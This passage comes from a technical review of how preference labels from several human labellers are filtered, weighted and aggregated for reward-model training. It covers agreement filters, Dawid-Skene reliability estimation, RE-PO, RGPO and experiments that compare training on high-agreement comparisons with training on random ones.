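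Their pipeline collected more data whenever the current reward model contradicted a gold label, retrieving up to eight similar pairs for labelling. It retrieved four pairs if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 60%, and one if the probability was 95%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar gold pairs as examples, and the pipeline combined their answers. In a second stage, which used no human labellers, the pipeline kept a pair without relabelling it if the reward model confidently predicted the recorded preference.

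This kind of agreement is easy to obtain, but the judges aren't independent. The reward model was trained on labels from the same pipeline, so if those labels favour long answers, it will assign high confidence to more labels that do the same. Checking labels against the gold set can reveal the error only if the people who verified the set didn't share that preference.

| Project | Use of the labels | Reported agreement | Treatment of disagreement |
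|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Training | 72% between labellers | Usually one label, kept |
| *BeaverTails* | Training | 88–92% after two months | Batch must reach 90% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Training | 98% with experts on one task | Discard labels that fail an expert check |
| Cheng and colleagues | Training | Fleiss' kappa 0.68 | Formula converts scores to a win or tie |
| Jin and colleagues | Test | 15% of items in conflict | Drop |
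| Liu and colleagues (research reports) | Test | 63%, then about 85% | Discuss, then drop |

### Discussion can produce conformity

In OpenAI's 2020 project, agreement among the researchers rose to 95% when they discussed their comparisons. The discussion may have helped them find more errors, but people also give way because they are outnumbered, a colleague is senior or they want to finish, and agreement rises just as much in those cases.

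Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and they always reach a consensus. The accuracy of the consensus depends on how they reach it.

| How the panel settles disagreements | Agreement afterwards | Consensus is right | Two separate panels match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the senior expert | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Everyone follows the majority | 100% | 90% | 81% |
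| Anyone who is right can prove it | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The last column distinguishes the three cases, which agreement within the panel can't do. A project that relies on discussion should therefore have a second panel settle some of the same comparisons without seeing the first panel's answers. It should also record everyone's label before the discussion starts. If the person in the minority almost always changes sides, the discussion is probably producing the same labels as a majority vote, at extra cost. Two panels can still agree on wrong labels if both have learned the same mistaken rule.

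Calibration carries a milder version of this risk. Stiennon and colleagues let labellers discuss difficult comparisons in the chat room. This probably made their standards more consistent, but some labels from different people may reflect the same conversation.

### What an agreement filter does to reward gaps

Dropping disputed comparisons changes the rewards that training infers from the rest. Suppose each of $n$ labellers independently prefers output A to output B with probability $p$, and the project keeps a comparison only if they are unanimous. They all choose A with probability $p^n$ and all choose B with probability $(1-p)^n$. Among the comparisons that survive, the odds in favour of A are

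$$\frac{p^n}{(1-p)^n} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^n$$

The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so raising the odds to the power $n$ multiplies the gap by $n$. The table shows the result for three labellers.

| Labellers who prefer A | Gap without the filter | Comparisons kept | Kept labels that favour A | Gap with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 26% | 65% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 37% | 93% | 2.54 |
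| 90% | 2.20 | 73% | 99.9% | 6.59 |

In the middle row, 30% of labellers prefer B, but only 7% of the labels left after filtering are for B. If B really is worse, the filter has removed most of the mistakes, but if the 30% simply have different tastes, it has removed most of the evidence of that difference.

When a vote isn't unanimous, the multiplier is the winning margin. A 4–1 vote has a margin of 3, so it is as strong evidence for the majority's choice as a 3–0 vote. A filter that requires at least four of five experts to agree keeps votes with margins of 3 and 5. When $p$ is 70%, this filter keeps 56% of comparisons and multiplies the gap by about 3.4, while requiring all five to agree keeps 17% and multiplies it by 5. Taking the majority of three votes multiplies the gap by about 1.5 at the same $p$, even if no comparisons are dropped. Training on all three labels separately leaves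 the gap unchanged.

If the filter multiplies every gap by the same number, the reward model still ranks outputs in the same order. The policy changes, however, because larger gaps count for more relative to the penalty for departing from the starting model. In the earlier example, where the true gap is 1, a three-labeller filter would raise the share of A in the language model's outputs from 88% to 99.8%. Developers can undo this by making the penalty three times as strong.

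Developers have no such simple correction when the multiplier varies. If some comparisons have three labels and others five, requiring unanimity multiplies the first group's gaps by 3 and the second group's by 5. Adding unfiltered comparisons with one label each introduces a third scale. Labellers who influence one another also reduce the multiplier, down to 1 if everyone copies the same person. When 99.9% of the surviving labels favour the same response, almost nothing stops the gap from growing, so its size in practice depends largely on when the developers stop training.

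The filter also doesn't correct the distortion caused by experts knowing one situation better than another. In the earlier example, the true gap was 1 in both situations, but the inferred gaps were 3 in the familiar one and 0.3 in the unfamiliar one. Keeping only the comparisons on which three such experts agree would raise these to 9 and 0.9, so the familiar gap would still be ten times as large. The filter would reduce the share of wrong labels in the unfamiliar situation from 43% to 29%. But it would keep only 27% of the comparisons there, compared with 86% in the familiar situation, so the reward model would have less data on the situation the experts know less well. Recovering the true gap in both situations would require estimating how reliable the experts are in each.

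## Weighting experts by estimated reliability

Agreement filters count every expert's vote equally. Some crowdsourcing projects instead use statistical methods to weight votes. These methods can also give the votes of more reliable experts more weight in preference labels, even when nobody knows the correct labels.

### Finding reliable experts without an answer key

The agreement rate between two experts can't show which of them is better, but the rates among three can. Suppose every comparison has two options and a correct answer, and the experts make mistakes independently. If A and B are right with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and they agree on a share $a_{AB}$ of comparisons, then

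$$2a_{AB} - 1 = (2p_A - 1)(2p_B - 1)$$

Adding a third expert, C, gives three such equations and three unknowns. Solving them for A gives

$$(2p_A - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{AB} - 1)(2a_{AC} - 1)}{2a_{BC} - 1}$$

Suppose A agrees with each of B and C 58% of the time, while B and C agree with each other 52% of the time. The right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64, so $2p_A - 1$ is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for B and for C. A's figure is higher because A agrees with both B and C more often than they agree with each other.

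As with two experts, the equation has a second solution below one half, so the project again has to assume that its experts generally do better than chance.

It also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of B and C's agreement rate is 1.6 percentage points, almost as large as the 2 points by which the rate exceeds chance. The formula divides by twice that excess, so the estimate for A could be far off. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

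### The Dawid-Skene procedure

The Dawid-Skene procedure extends this idea to any number of labellers, even if each has labelled only some of the comparisons. It has four steps.

1. Guess the true label of every comparison, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each labeller's error rates from them.
3. Use the error rates to re-estimate the true labels, giving more weight to labellers who make fewer errors.
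4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for preference labels with three possible answers: first better, second better or a tie. Each labeller $j$ has a table whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that they answer $k$ when the truth is $t$. The table can describe habits as well as accuracy. For example, someone who avoids taking sides will have high probabilities in the column for ties.

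In step 3, the probability that the true answer to comparison $i$ is $t$ is

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is labeller $j$'s answer, $\pi_t$ is the estimated share of all comparisons whose true answer is $t$, and the products run over the people who labelled that comparison. The guesses are now probabilities, so step 2 counts in fractions. A comparison that is 80% likely to favour the first output counts as 0.8 of a comparison when the procedure estimates how people answer if the first output is better.

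Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the procedure can converge to a solution that is only locally optimal.

Suppose the method starts from the majority votes of A, B and C and has unlimited data. A matches the majority 82% of the time, and B and C each match it 76% of the time. These figures understate A's lead because each expert's own vote helps decide the majority. In later rounds, B's and C's estimates fall towards 60%, while A's dips and then climbs towards 90%. A's vote does not outweigh B's and C's combined until the seventh guess. A project that stopped after three or four rounds would still side with B and C whenever they both disagreed with A.

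### How much each vote should count

With two options that are equally likely to be right, and labellers who are equally accurate on both, step 3 becomes a weighted vote. An independent labeller with reliability $p$ gets the weight

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-odds that the first output is better equal the total weight of the experts who chose it minus the total weight of those who chose the second.

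| Reliability | Weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A labeller who guesses gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the option they rejected. Five labellers who are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.03, which is less than the weight of one labeller who is right 90% of the time.

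If A prefers the first output while B and C prefer the second, the total is 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41, or about 1.39, so the first output is still 80% likely to be better. Over many comparisons, a plain majority of these three experts would be right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90% of the time. The weighted vote always matches A's choice, but B and C affect how likely that choice is to be right: 95% if both agree with A, 90% if one does and 80% if neither does.

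Now suppose the experts cast the same votes in a situation that A doesn't know and B does.

| | A's reliability | B's reliability | C's reliability | Chance that A's choice is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knows the situation | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 80% |
| A doesn't know it | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 8% |

If both situations were equally common and the project had only each expert's average reliability, it would use 0.725 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.60 for C. In both situations, it would then estimate a 37% chance that the first output is better and choose the second, which is probably wrong in the first situation. The expertise problem therefore also affects how votes are counted, and the weights need to depend on the situation as well as the person.

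### When agreement points to the wrong expert

Reliability estimates fail badly when experts share their mistakes. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 60% of the time, but B and C always give the same answer because they learned the subject from the same teacher. Each of them then agrees with A 58% of the time. From these agreement rates, the formula gives an estimated reliability of 100% for B and C and 58% for A. The error can't be detected from these three experts' labels alone.

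Weighting also does damage when most of the experts make the same mistake. If three of five experts misunderstand the question in the same way, the two who understand it will look unreliable. A plain vote would at least record the 3–2 split, but a weighted vote may make the wrong answer look almost certain.

Some labellers also provide too few labels for a project to judge their reliability. Even with an answer key, an accuracy estimate based on ten labels from someone who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. When Huang and colleagues estimated reliability for the 227 annotators of MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, the annotators with very low scores were mainly those who had labelled few comparisons. A project can limit such errors by keeping a new labeller's estimate close to the group average until they have provided enough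 labels.

### Weights from a single calculation

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) replaces the repeated guessing with one calculation. Every user labels every pair of clips, giving +1 if they prefer the first clip and −1 if they prefer the second. The researchers compute the covariance matrix of these labels, which measures how closely each pair of users' answers vary together. They then weight each user's vote by that user's entry in the leading eigenvector, a list of numbers that captures the strongest pattern in the matrix.

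The method uses the same relationship as the three-expert formula. When answers are balanced and mistakes are independent, the covariance between A's and B's answers is $(2p_A - 1)(2p_B - 1)$. A reliable user's answers therefore covary more strongly with everyone else's, and the method gives them a larger weight.

The effect is weaker in a small panel because the table's diagonal matters more there than in a larger one. The diagonal compares each user with themselves, which doesn't measure reliability. For A, B and C, the calculation as Chhan and colleagues describe it gives weights in the ratio 1 to 0.77 to 0.77, so B and C would still outvote A.

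Chhan and colleagues tested random crowds of 7, 11 and 15 simulated users, with 100 crowds of each size. Most users had error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points, and the advantage grew as users' error rates varied more. In nearly all crowds, the weighted labels were also more accurate than those of the crowd's best user.

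They then trained agents on three simulated movement tasks with a crowd of 15, chosen because weighting raised the accuracy of its labels by about 4 points. Agents trained on the weighted labels earned higher returns on all three tasks than agents trained on unweighted labels. The difference was smaller with another crowd, for which weighted and unweighted labels were about equally accurate. For each average, the researchers used only six of ten runs, leaving out the best two and the worst two.

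In another experiment, 11 simulated users wanted a hopping robot to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of a point around zero. A low weight can therefore reflect a different goal rather than carelessness. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups stopped disagreeing and the weights no longer separated them.

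The simulated users made independent mistakes, as the method assumes, but real experts may not. Every user also had to label every pair, so a panel of 15 experts would need 15 labels per comparison.

### Comparing labellers with the model

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) needs only one label per comparison, if the dataset records who gave it. It estimates each labeller's reliability from their agreement with the model being trained instead of with other labellers.

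RE-PO can modify several training methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but an output's reward depends on how much more likely the model being trained is to produce it than the starting model.

Let $\eta$ be a labeller's reliability and $P$ the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer being the true preference. The chance of seeing that label is

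$$\eta P + (1 - \eta)(1 - P)$$

With $\eta$ at 0.95 this is 0.9P + 0.05, the blanket allowance for mistakes that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017. Cao and colleagues estimate a separate $\eta$ for each labeller. The probability that a particular label is correct is then

$$w = \frac{\eta P}{\eta P + (1 - \eta)(1 - P)}$$

Suppose a labeller prefers the response whose reward is lower by 1, so that $P$ is 0.27. If the labeller's reliability is 0.9, the label is still 77% likely to be correct. If it is 0.6, the label is only 36% likely to be correct, and training favours the opposite label. The method uses this probability, $w$, in place of $\mu$ in the loss, then sets each labeller's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels. In practice, it updates the average gradually after each small batch of data.

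A fixed $\mu$ of 0.77 would keep the gap constant. RE-PO recalculates $w$ as the model changes, so a label moves towards full strength as the model assigns it a higher probability, and its direction is reversed if that probability keeps falling.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, estimating a separate reliability for each of the 227 labellers. They scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judge compares each model's answers with reference answers. The win rates below correct for the judge's preference for longer answers.

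| Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The gains were 2.7 and 4.1 points with a different language model as the judge. The labellers were real, but the test measures the trained model, so it doesn't show whether the people with low scores had made more mistakes. Cao and colleagues checked the reliability estimates only with artificial errors. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, added noise to copies of a dataset, and found that the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones.

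The method is also sensitive to the initial reliability value. In tests on another dataset, which treated all the labels as coming from one labeller, it raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% when this value was 0.9. With values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99, the win rate was only about 31%, so more than half of the gain depended on choosing the right value.

Using the model as the standard removes the need for overlap, but it creates a new version of the mistaken-majority problem, because an expert who is right where the model is wrong will look unreliable. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, and they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as reliable. Specialist questions are a likely place for this to happen, since projects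 hire experts partly for knowledge the model lacks.

### Reversing a consistently wrong expert

A labeller who is right 10% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, if the people using the labels know to reverse them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies this to reward learning by giving each expert a trust value, which replaces β in the Boltzmann model but can be negative. The method learns the rewards and trust values together. An expert's trust value rises if their labels fit the current rewards, moves towards zero if they guess, and becomes negative if their labels consistently contradict the rewards. A negative value reverses the expert's labels.

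Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from the labels alone which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every expert. The first update therefore counts every expert's vote equally and moves the rewards toward the majority's preferences.

This was tested on simulated experts whose types were known. Training found the right direction in all 200 runs when three experts were reliable and one preferred the worse output, but in none when only one was reliable and the other three preferred the worse output. When training started from large random rewards instead, it succeeded in only 36% of runs, even with reliable experts in the majority.

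The researchers also trained simulated robots with four experts, one of whom gave reversed preferences. Each expert labelled different pairs, so the method couldn't use votes on the same comparison. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% when it trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, which treats all labels equally, stayed near zero, and the best competing method succeeded about half as often as the new one. When the fourth expert guessed at random instead, the methods' results were much closer.

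Hosseini and colleagues compared their method with a Dawid-Skene-style one that learned each expert's probability of giving the correct label. In a walking task with two reliable experts, two guessers and one who gave reversed preferences, their method, which uses signed trust values, reached a return of about 950. The Dawid-Skene-style method levelled off at about 850 and later fell to roughly 700. The comparison used a single mixture of simulated experts, so it doesn't show that signed trust is better in general.

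Few real experts are likely to be wrong about everything. An expert who always prefers the longer answer is right whenever the longer answer is better, and a single trust value can't reverse only the labels that expert gets wrong. In the simulations, an expert who reversed preferences only some of the time received a trust value near zero or slightly above it, so the method mostly ignored them.

### Reliability that changes with the situation

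All of these methods give each person one overall reliability, so none can reproduce the change from 80% to 8% in the earlier example. The simplest remedy is to divide comparisons by subject and estimate reliability separately in each. But an expert with 200 labels spread evenly over ten subjects has only 20 labels per subject. For someone who is right 80% of the time, each estimate would then have a standard error of 9 percentage points, even if the correct answers were known.

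A model can share information between similar situations instead. Hosseini and colleagues describe a method by Czempin and colleagues (2025) that learns both the reward and a coefficient for each annotator, which can vary with the situation. The method assumes that no annotator is consistently wrong, and uses a trusted set of comparisons to decide which version of the trained model to keep. Another method, Deep Crowd-BT, estimates reliability for each comparison from the annotator's identity, other people's labels and the current reward model's prediction.

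A project can also tie reliability to how hard an item is to judge. Two long mathematical proofs are harder to compare than two short greetings, so the project could assume a lower β for everyone who compares the proofs. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed reliability-aware preference learning for language models in 2025. According to Hosseini and colleagues, this method estimates the reliability of individual judgements and uses the estimates to weight reward model training. But accounting for difficulty alone wouldn't solve the example of A and B, because the situation that is hard for A is easy for B.

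### Weighting the comparison instead of the person

Huang and colleagues combine both kinds of weight in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), presented at ICML 2026. RGPO first runs the Dawid-Skene procedure to infer a label for each comparison and a reliability score for each annotator. It then drops comparisons whose most probable label is a tie and multiplies the loss on each remaining comparison by a weight that depends on how much the reliable annotators agree.

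To find that weight, RGPO ignores votes for a tie and lets each other annotator vote in proportion to their reliability score. If $P$ is the resulting share for the first output, the agreement score is

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The weight on the loss is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ controls how sharply it rises with agreement.

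With λ at 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50, so disputed comparisons keep more than half the influence of unanimous ones. The two stages can also produce conflicting results. If experts A, B and C have reliability scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and A disagrees with the other two, the first stage can choose A's answer with 80% confidence. The second stage uses the scores directly instead of their log-odds, so it gives A only 43% of the vote and weights the comparison as if it were almost evenly split.

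Huang and colleagues used real labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, adding RGPO to DPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose by about 1 point on AlpacaEval 2 and fell by about 1 point on Arena-Hard.

They also removed each stage in turn from the Llama-3-8B version.

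| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The Dawid-Skene labels accounted for most of the improvement, and weighting by agreement did little without them. Part of that improvement may come from filtering. Ties were left out of training, and Dawid-Skene classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under plain voting. Dropping the comparisons that annotators said they were least confident about also raised the Arena-Hard result, to 45.2%, without any estimate of reliability.

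RGPO's reliability scores averaged 0.65 on MultiPref, with most between 0.5 and 0.8, while RE-PO scored most of the same 227 people close to 1. The scales differ because RGPO averages accuracy over three possible answers, including ties, and RE-PO's scores move closer to 1 when its starting value is higher, so neither score directly estimates how often someone is right.

Huang and colleagues argue that their scores account for difficulty, so an annotator isn't unfairly penalized for labeling many ambiguous comparisons. This claim seems too strong. The procedure can class an ambiguous comparison as a tie, but it uses the same error table for an annotator's easy and hard comparisons. An annotator who receives harder comparisons will usually make more mistakes and get a lower score.

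HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the record, from first to sixth, as a stand-in for a person. The six positions had reliability scores from 0.48 to 0.70, so they differ in some way, but a single position may include labels from several people.

### Training on vote shares

A team that doesn't know who gave each label can still train on the votes by setting $\mu$ to the vote share. But the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap, whether the two outputs were similar or the labellers had strong, opposite reactions to them.

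Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, predict two numbers for each output: an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which describes how much people's judgements of it vary. The chance that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average reward is 1 higher, 92% of labellers will prefer A when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% will when both are 2.

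Vote shares alone don't determine the averages and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the predicted votes unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every average. Fang and colleagues therefore add *anchors*, labels that place each output's quality below a low threshold, above a high one or between the two. These labels give two probabilities for each output, which are enough to solve for its average and standard deviation.

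For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, an output with an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 16% chance of exceeding the higher one has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

The researchers trained reward models on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test set of preference pairs, for models built on Llama-3.2-3B.

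| Training method | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Average and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Average and variance, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Using vote shares instead of majority labels lowered accuracy on one dataset and raised it on the other. The benefit was clearer in the predicted probabilities, whose squared error on a second benchmark, PPE-P, fell from 0.295 to 0.236 for models trained on MultiPref. Predicting a variance without anchors made little difference overall.

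Anchors helped most on RewardBench, but they came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from the human labellers. They gave the new models information about quality that models trained without anchors didn't have, which may explain much of the gain. On PPE-P, the anchored model from the table's first column was slightly less accurate than the one trained on vote shares alone (58.2% against 59.3%).

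This also makes the variance hard to interpret, because it is supposed to describe how far people differ, but AI scores help determine its size. The variance could still be useful for choosing outputs. When Fang and colleagues used their models to pick the best of several answers, penalising answers with high variance led to better choices, as judged by a separate reward model.

Anchors can't correct the votes themselves. If most labellers overlook the same factual error, the vote share will favour the wrong answer, and without labeller identities the project can't give more weight to the person who noticed it.

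## Whether selecting for agreement improves the trained system

Three experiments have tested models trained on the comparisons that labellers agreed on most against models trained on other comparisons from the same pool. Selecting for agreement did not clearly improve the model in any of them, although training on the comparisons with the least agreement worked poorly in the two that tried it. None of the labellers were subject experts, so the results concern agreement among ordinary or trained labellers.

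### A simulated walker and a large crowd

Metcalf and colleagues asked 50 people about each pair of clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk and run. In every round they collected votes on 200 new pairs but used only 100 to update the reward model. After the first round they compared choosing the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest agreement and a random 100. They then trained policies on each set for 20,000 steps.

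The table gives each policy's normalised return, which is the reward it earned under the task's own formula divided by the reward earned by a policy trained directly on that formula. A value of 1 means the two policies earned the same reward.

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

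Training on random pairs worked better than training on high-agreement pairs for standing and much better for walking. High-agreement pairs worked better for running, but by less than one standard deviation. Low-agreement pairs worked worst for all three tasks.

This filter was mild because the crowd agreed on little. The figure had so far only moved at random and explored, and Fleiss' kappa across the 200 pairs was about 0.1. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, so the crowd was still divided on most of the top 100. The top 100 and the bottom 100 also shared 27 pairs, because the researchers had discarded the 27 pairs for which the majority answer was "cannot tell", leaving 173. A stricter filter might have worked better, but it would have left about 30 pairs to train on.

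Weak preferences may be part of why the random pairs were useful. Metcalf and colleagues also labelled the first-round pairs with the task's formula, which never produced a tie. Policies trained on these synthetic labels had returns of 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96, lower than those of policies trained on the crowd's labels for random pairs. The researchers suggest that the crowd's labels worked better because they included ties. A tie trains the reward model to give two clips similar rewards, and a filter that keeps only clear preferences discards that information.

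Agreement rose as training continued, and kappa reached 0.45 in the last round. Until then, policies trained on human labels had performed about as well as those trained on synthetic labels. Afterwards they fell behind, with average returns of 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53 on the three tasks, compared with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.60 for policies trained on synthetic labels.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the goal. This is compatible with rising agreement if most pairs by then contained one obviously better clip, while the remaining differences were too fine for people to see. The researchers also scored every policy with the formula that produced the synthetic labels, which favours the policies trained on those labels. The crowd may have agreed on a different goal from the one the formula measures. When people trained a policy to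 walk, it ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once. The result therefore shows only that rising agreement doesn't guarantee a better policy, not that agreement made the policies worse.

The labellers came from an anonymous crowdsourcing platform and only needed to be able to read English. Judging whether a figure is walking takes no special training, so the experiment provides little evidence about subjects where most people would have to guess.

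### Summaries with a mixture of votes

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested selection by agreement on text summaries. They took the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published, kept those with more than one labeller, and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. For example, all 22 labellers chose the same summary in one high-agreement comparison, while they split 11 to 11 in a low-agreement one.

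The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the spread improved fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The model trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the worst, as one would expect if many of its labels were close to random.

They then checked the reward models against expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall rank correlations, which are 1 if the model and the experts rank summaries in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The last column is a simple average of the other four.

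| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The spread was best for coherence and relevance, but the highest-agreement set was far better for factual consistency. A project that hires experts to catch factual errors might therefore choose the highest-agreement set. But it might not need to filter by agreement at all, because the random sample came close on factual consistency and had the best average.

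Gooding and Mansoor attribute the results to the difference in quality between the two summaries. People agree when one summary is obviously better, and a reward model can learn to recognise such cases from superficial features. Another possible reason is that, under the Bradley-Terry loss, easy comparisons soon have little effect on the reward model. Once the model gives the right answer a probability of 95%, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap has a magnitude of only 0.05 for a correct label, compared with 0.5 when the model is undecided.

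The accuracy test somewhat favoured the mixed sets because its randomly drawn comparisons included close calls, which the highest-agreement model had hardly seen in training. That is fair if the reward model will have to judge close calls in use, and it usually will, since a policy's outputs tend to be similar. But the test doesn't show which model is better on comparisons with a clear answer. The researchers also acknowledge that their random set resembled the spread, so the experiment is better evidence against narrowing the pool than for deliberately balancing it. A small lead could also be due to chance, since an accuracy near 70% on 1,267 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

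Finally, they used the reward models to train a small summariser and scored its output with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The spread again led to the highest scores and the low-agreement set to the lowest. Training with the highest-agreement reward model brought no improvement on two of the three versions of ROUGE. These scores are weak evidence about quality, because researchers turned to human preferences partly to capture what word overlap misses. ROUGE also had mostly lower correlations with the expert ratings than the three better reward models did.

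Stiennon and colleagues collected the training labels from contractors they had screened and coached, and from some of the researchers. These labelers had practice in judging summaries, but the experts in this study rated only the news summaries used for evaluation.

### Chat characters and two kinds of test

The most direct comparison comes from Meta, whose social apps let users talk to AI characters. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, had three trained annotators independently judge which of two replies was more engaging. From the same votes they made three training sets:

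- only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed;
- every pair with all three labels, including conflicting ones;
- every pair with one of its three labels, chosen at random.

The researchers trained two kinds of model on each set. A pointwise model scores each reply separately, as an ordinary reward model does, while a pairwise model reads both replies and picks one. They tested the models on pairs with one random label and on pairs with a unanimous label.

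| Training data | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three sets | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Models trained on unanimous pairs and models trained on one random label per pair scored within half a percentage point of each other on the unanimous test. The unanimous set was smaller, so each of its pairs probably improved the model more. But building it required three labels for every pair, including the pairs the researchers then dropped. Collecting only one label per pair would have cost a third as much and worked about as well.

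The choice of test set mattered much more. Training raised the pointwise model's accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the unanimous test, but by at most 1.2 points on the single-label test. Someone using only the single-label test might have concluded that the training had failed.

Split votes explain much of the difference. If half the pairs were unanimous, a gain of 4 points on those would raise the overall score by only 2, unless the model also improved on the other half. It has little room to improve there, because when annotators split two to one, even a model that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen label only two-thirds of the time. Such a model would score about 83% on the whole test.

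Training can average out conflicting labels across many similar pairs, but in a test set the same conflicts lower the highest possible score and shrink the measured differences between models. A project should therefore have several experts label each test comparison before doing the same for training data. It should still keep some disputed comparisons in the test set so that it includes cases that are hard to judge.

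Nie and colleagues didn't train chat models on the three sets, so they compared only reward models. They also warn that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Gooding and Mansoor's highest-agreement set had a high consistency score, which gives that warning some support.

### The missing experiment with experts

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the proposal. To run one, researchers would have several experts label the same comparisons, then compare a system trained on the labels the experts agreed on with one trained on single labels.

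The nearest case is *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 7,034 pairs of answers to health questions from public datasets and had three physicians label each pair independently. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, with an overall kappa of 0.47. Their labels matched the original users' preferences only 60–64% of the time, so the choice of labeller matters a good deal for medical answers.

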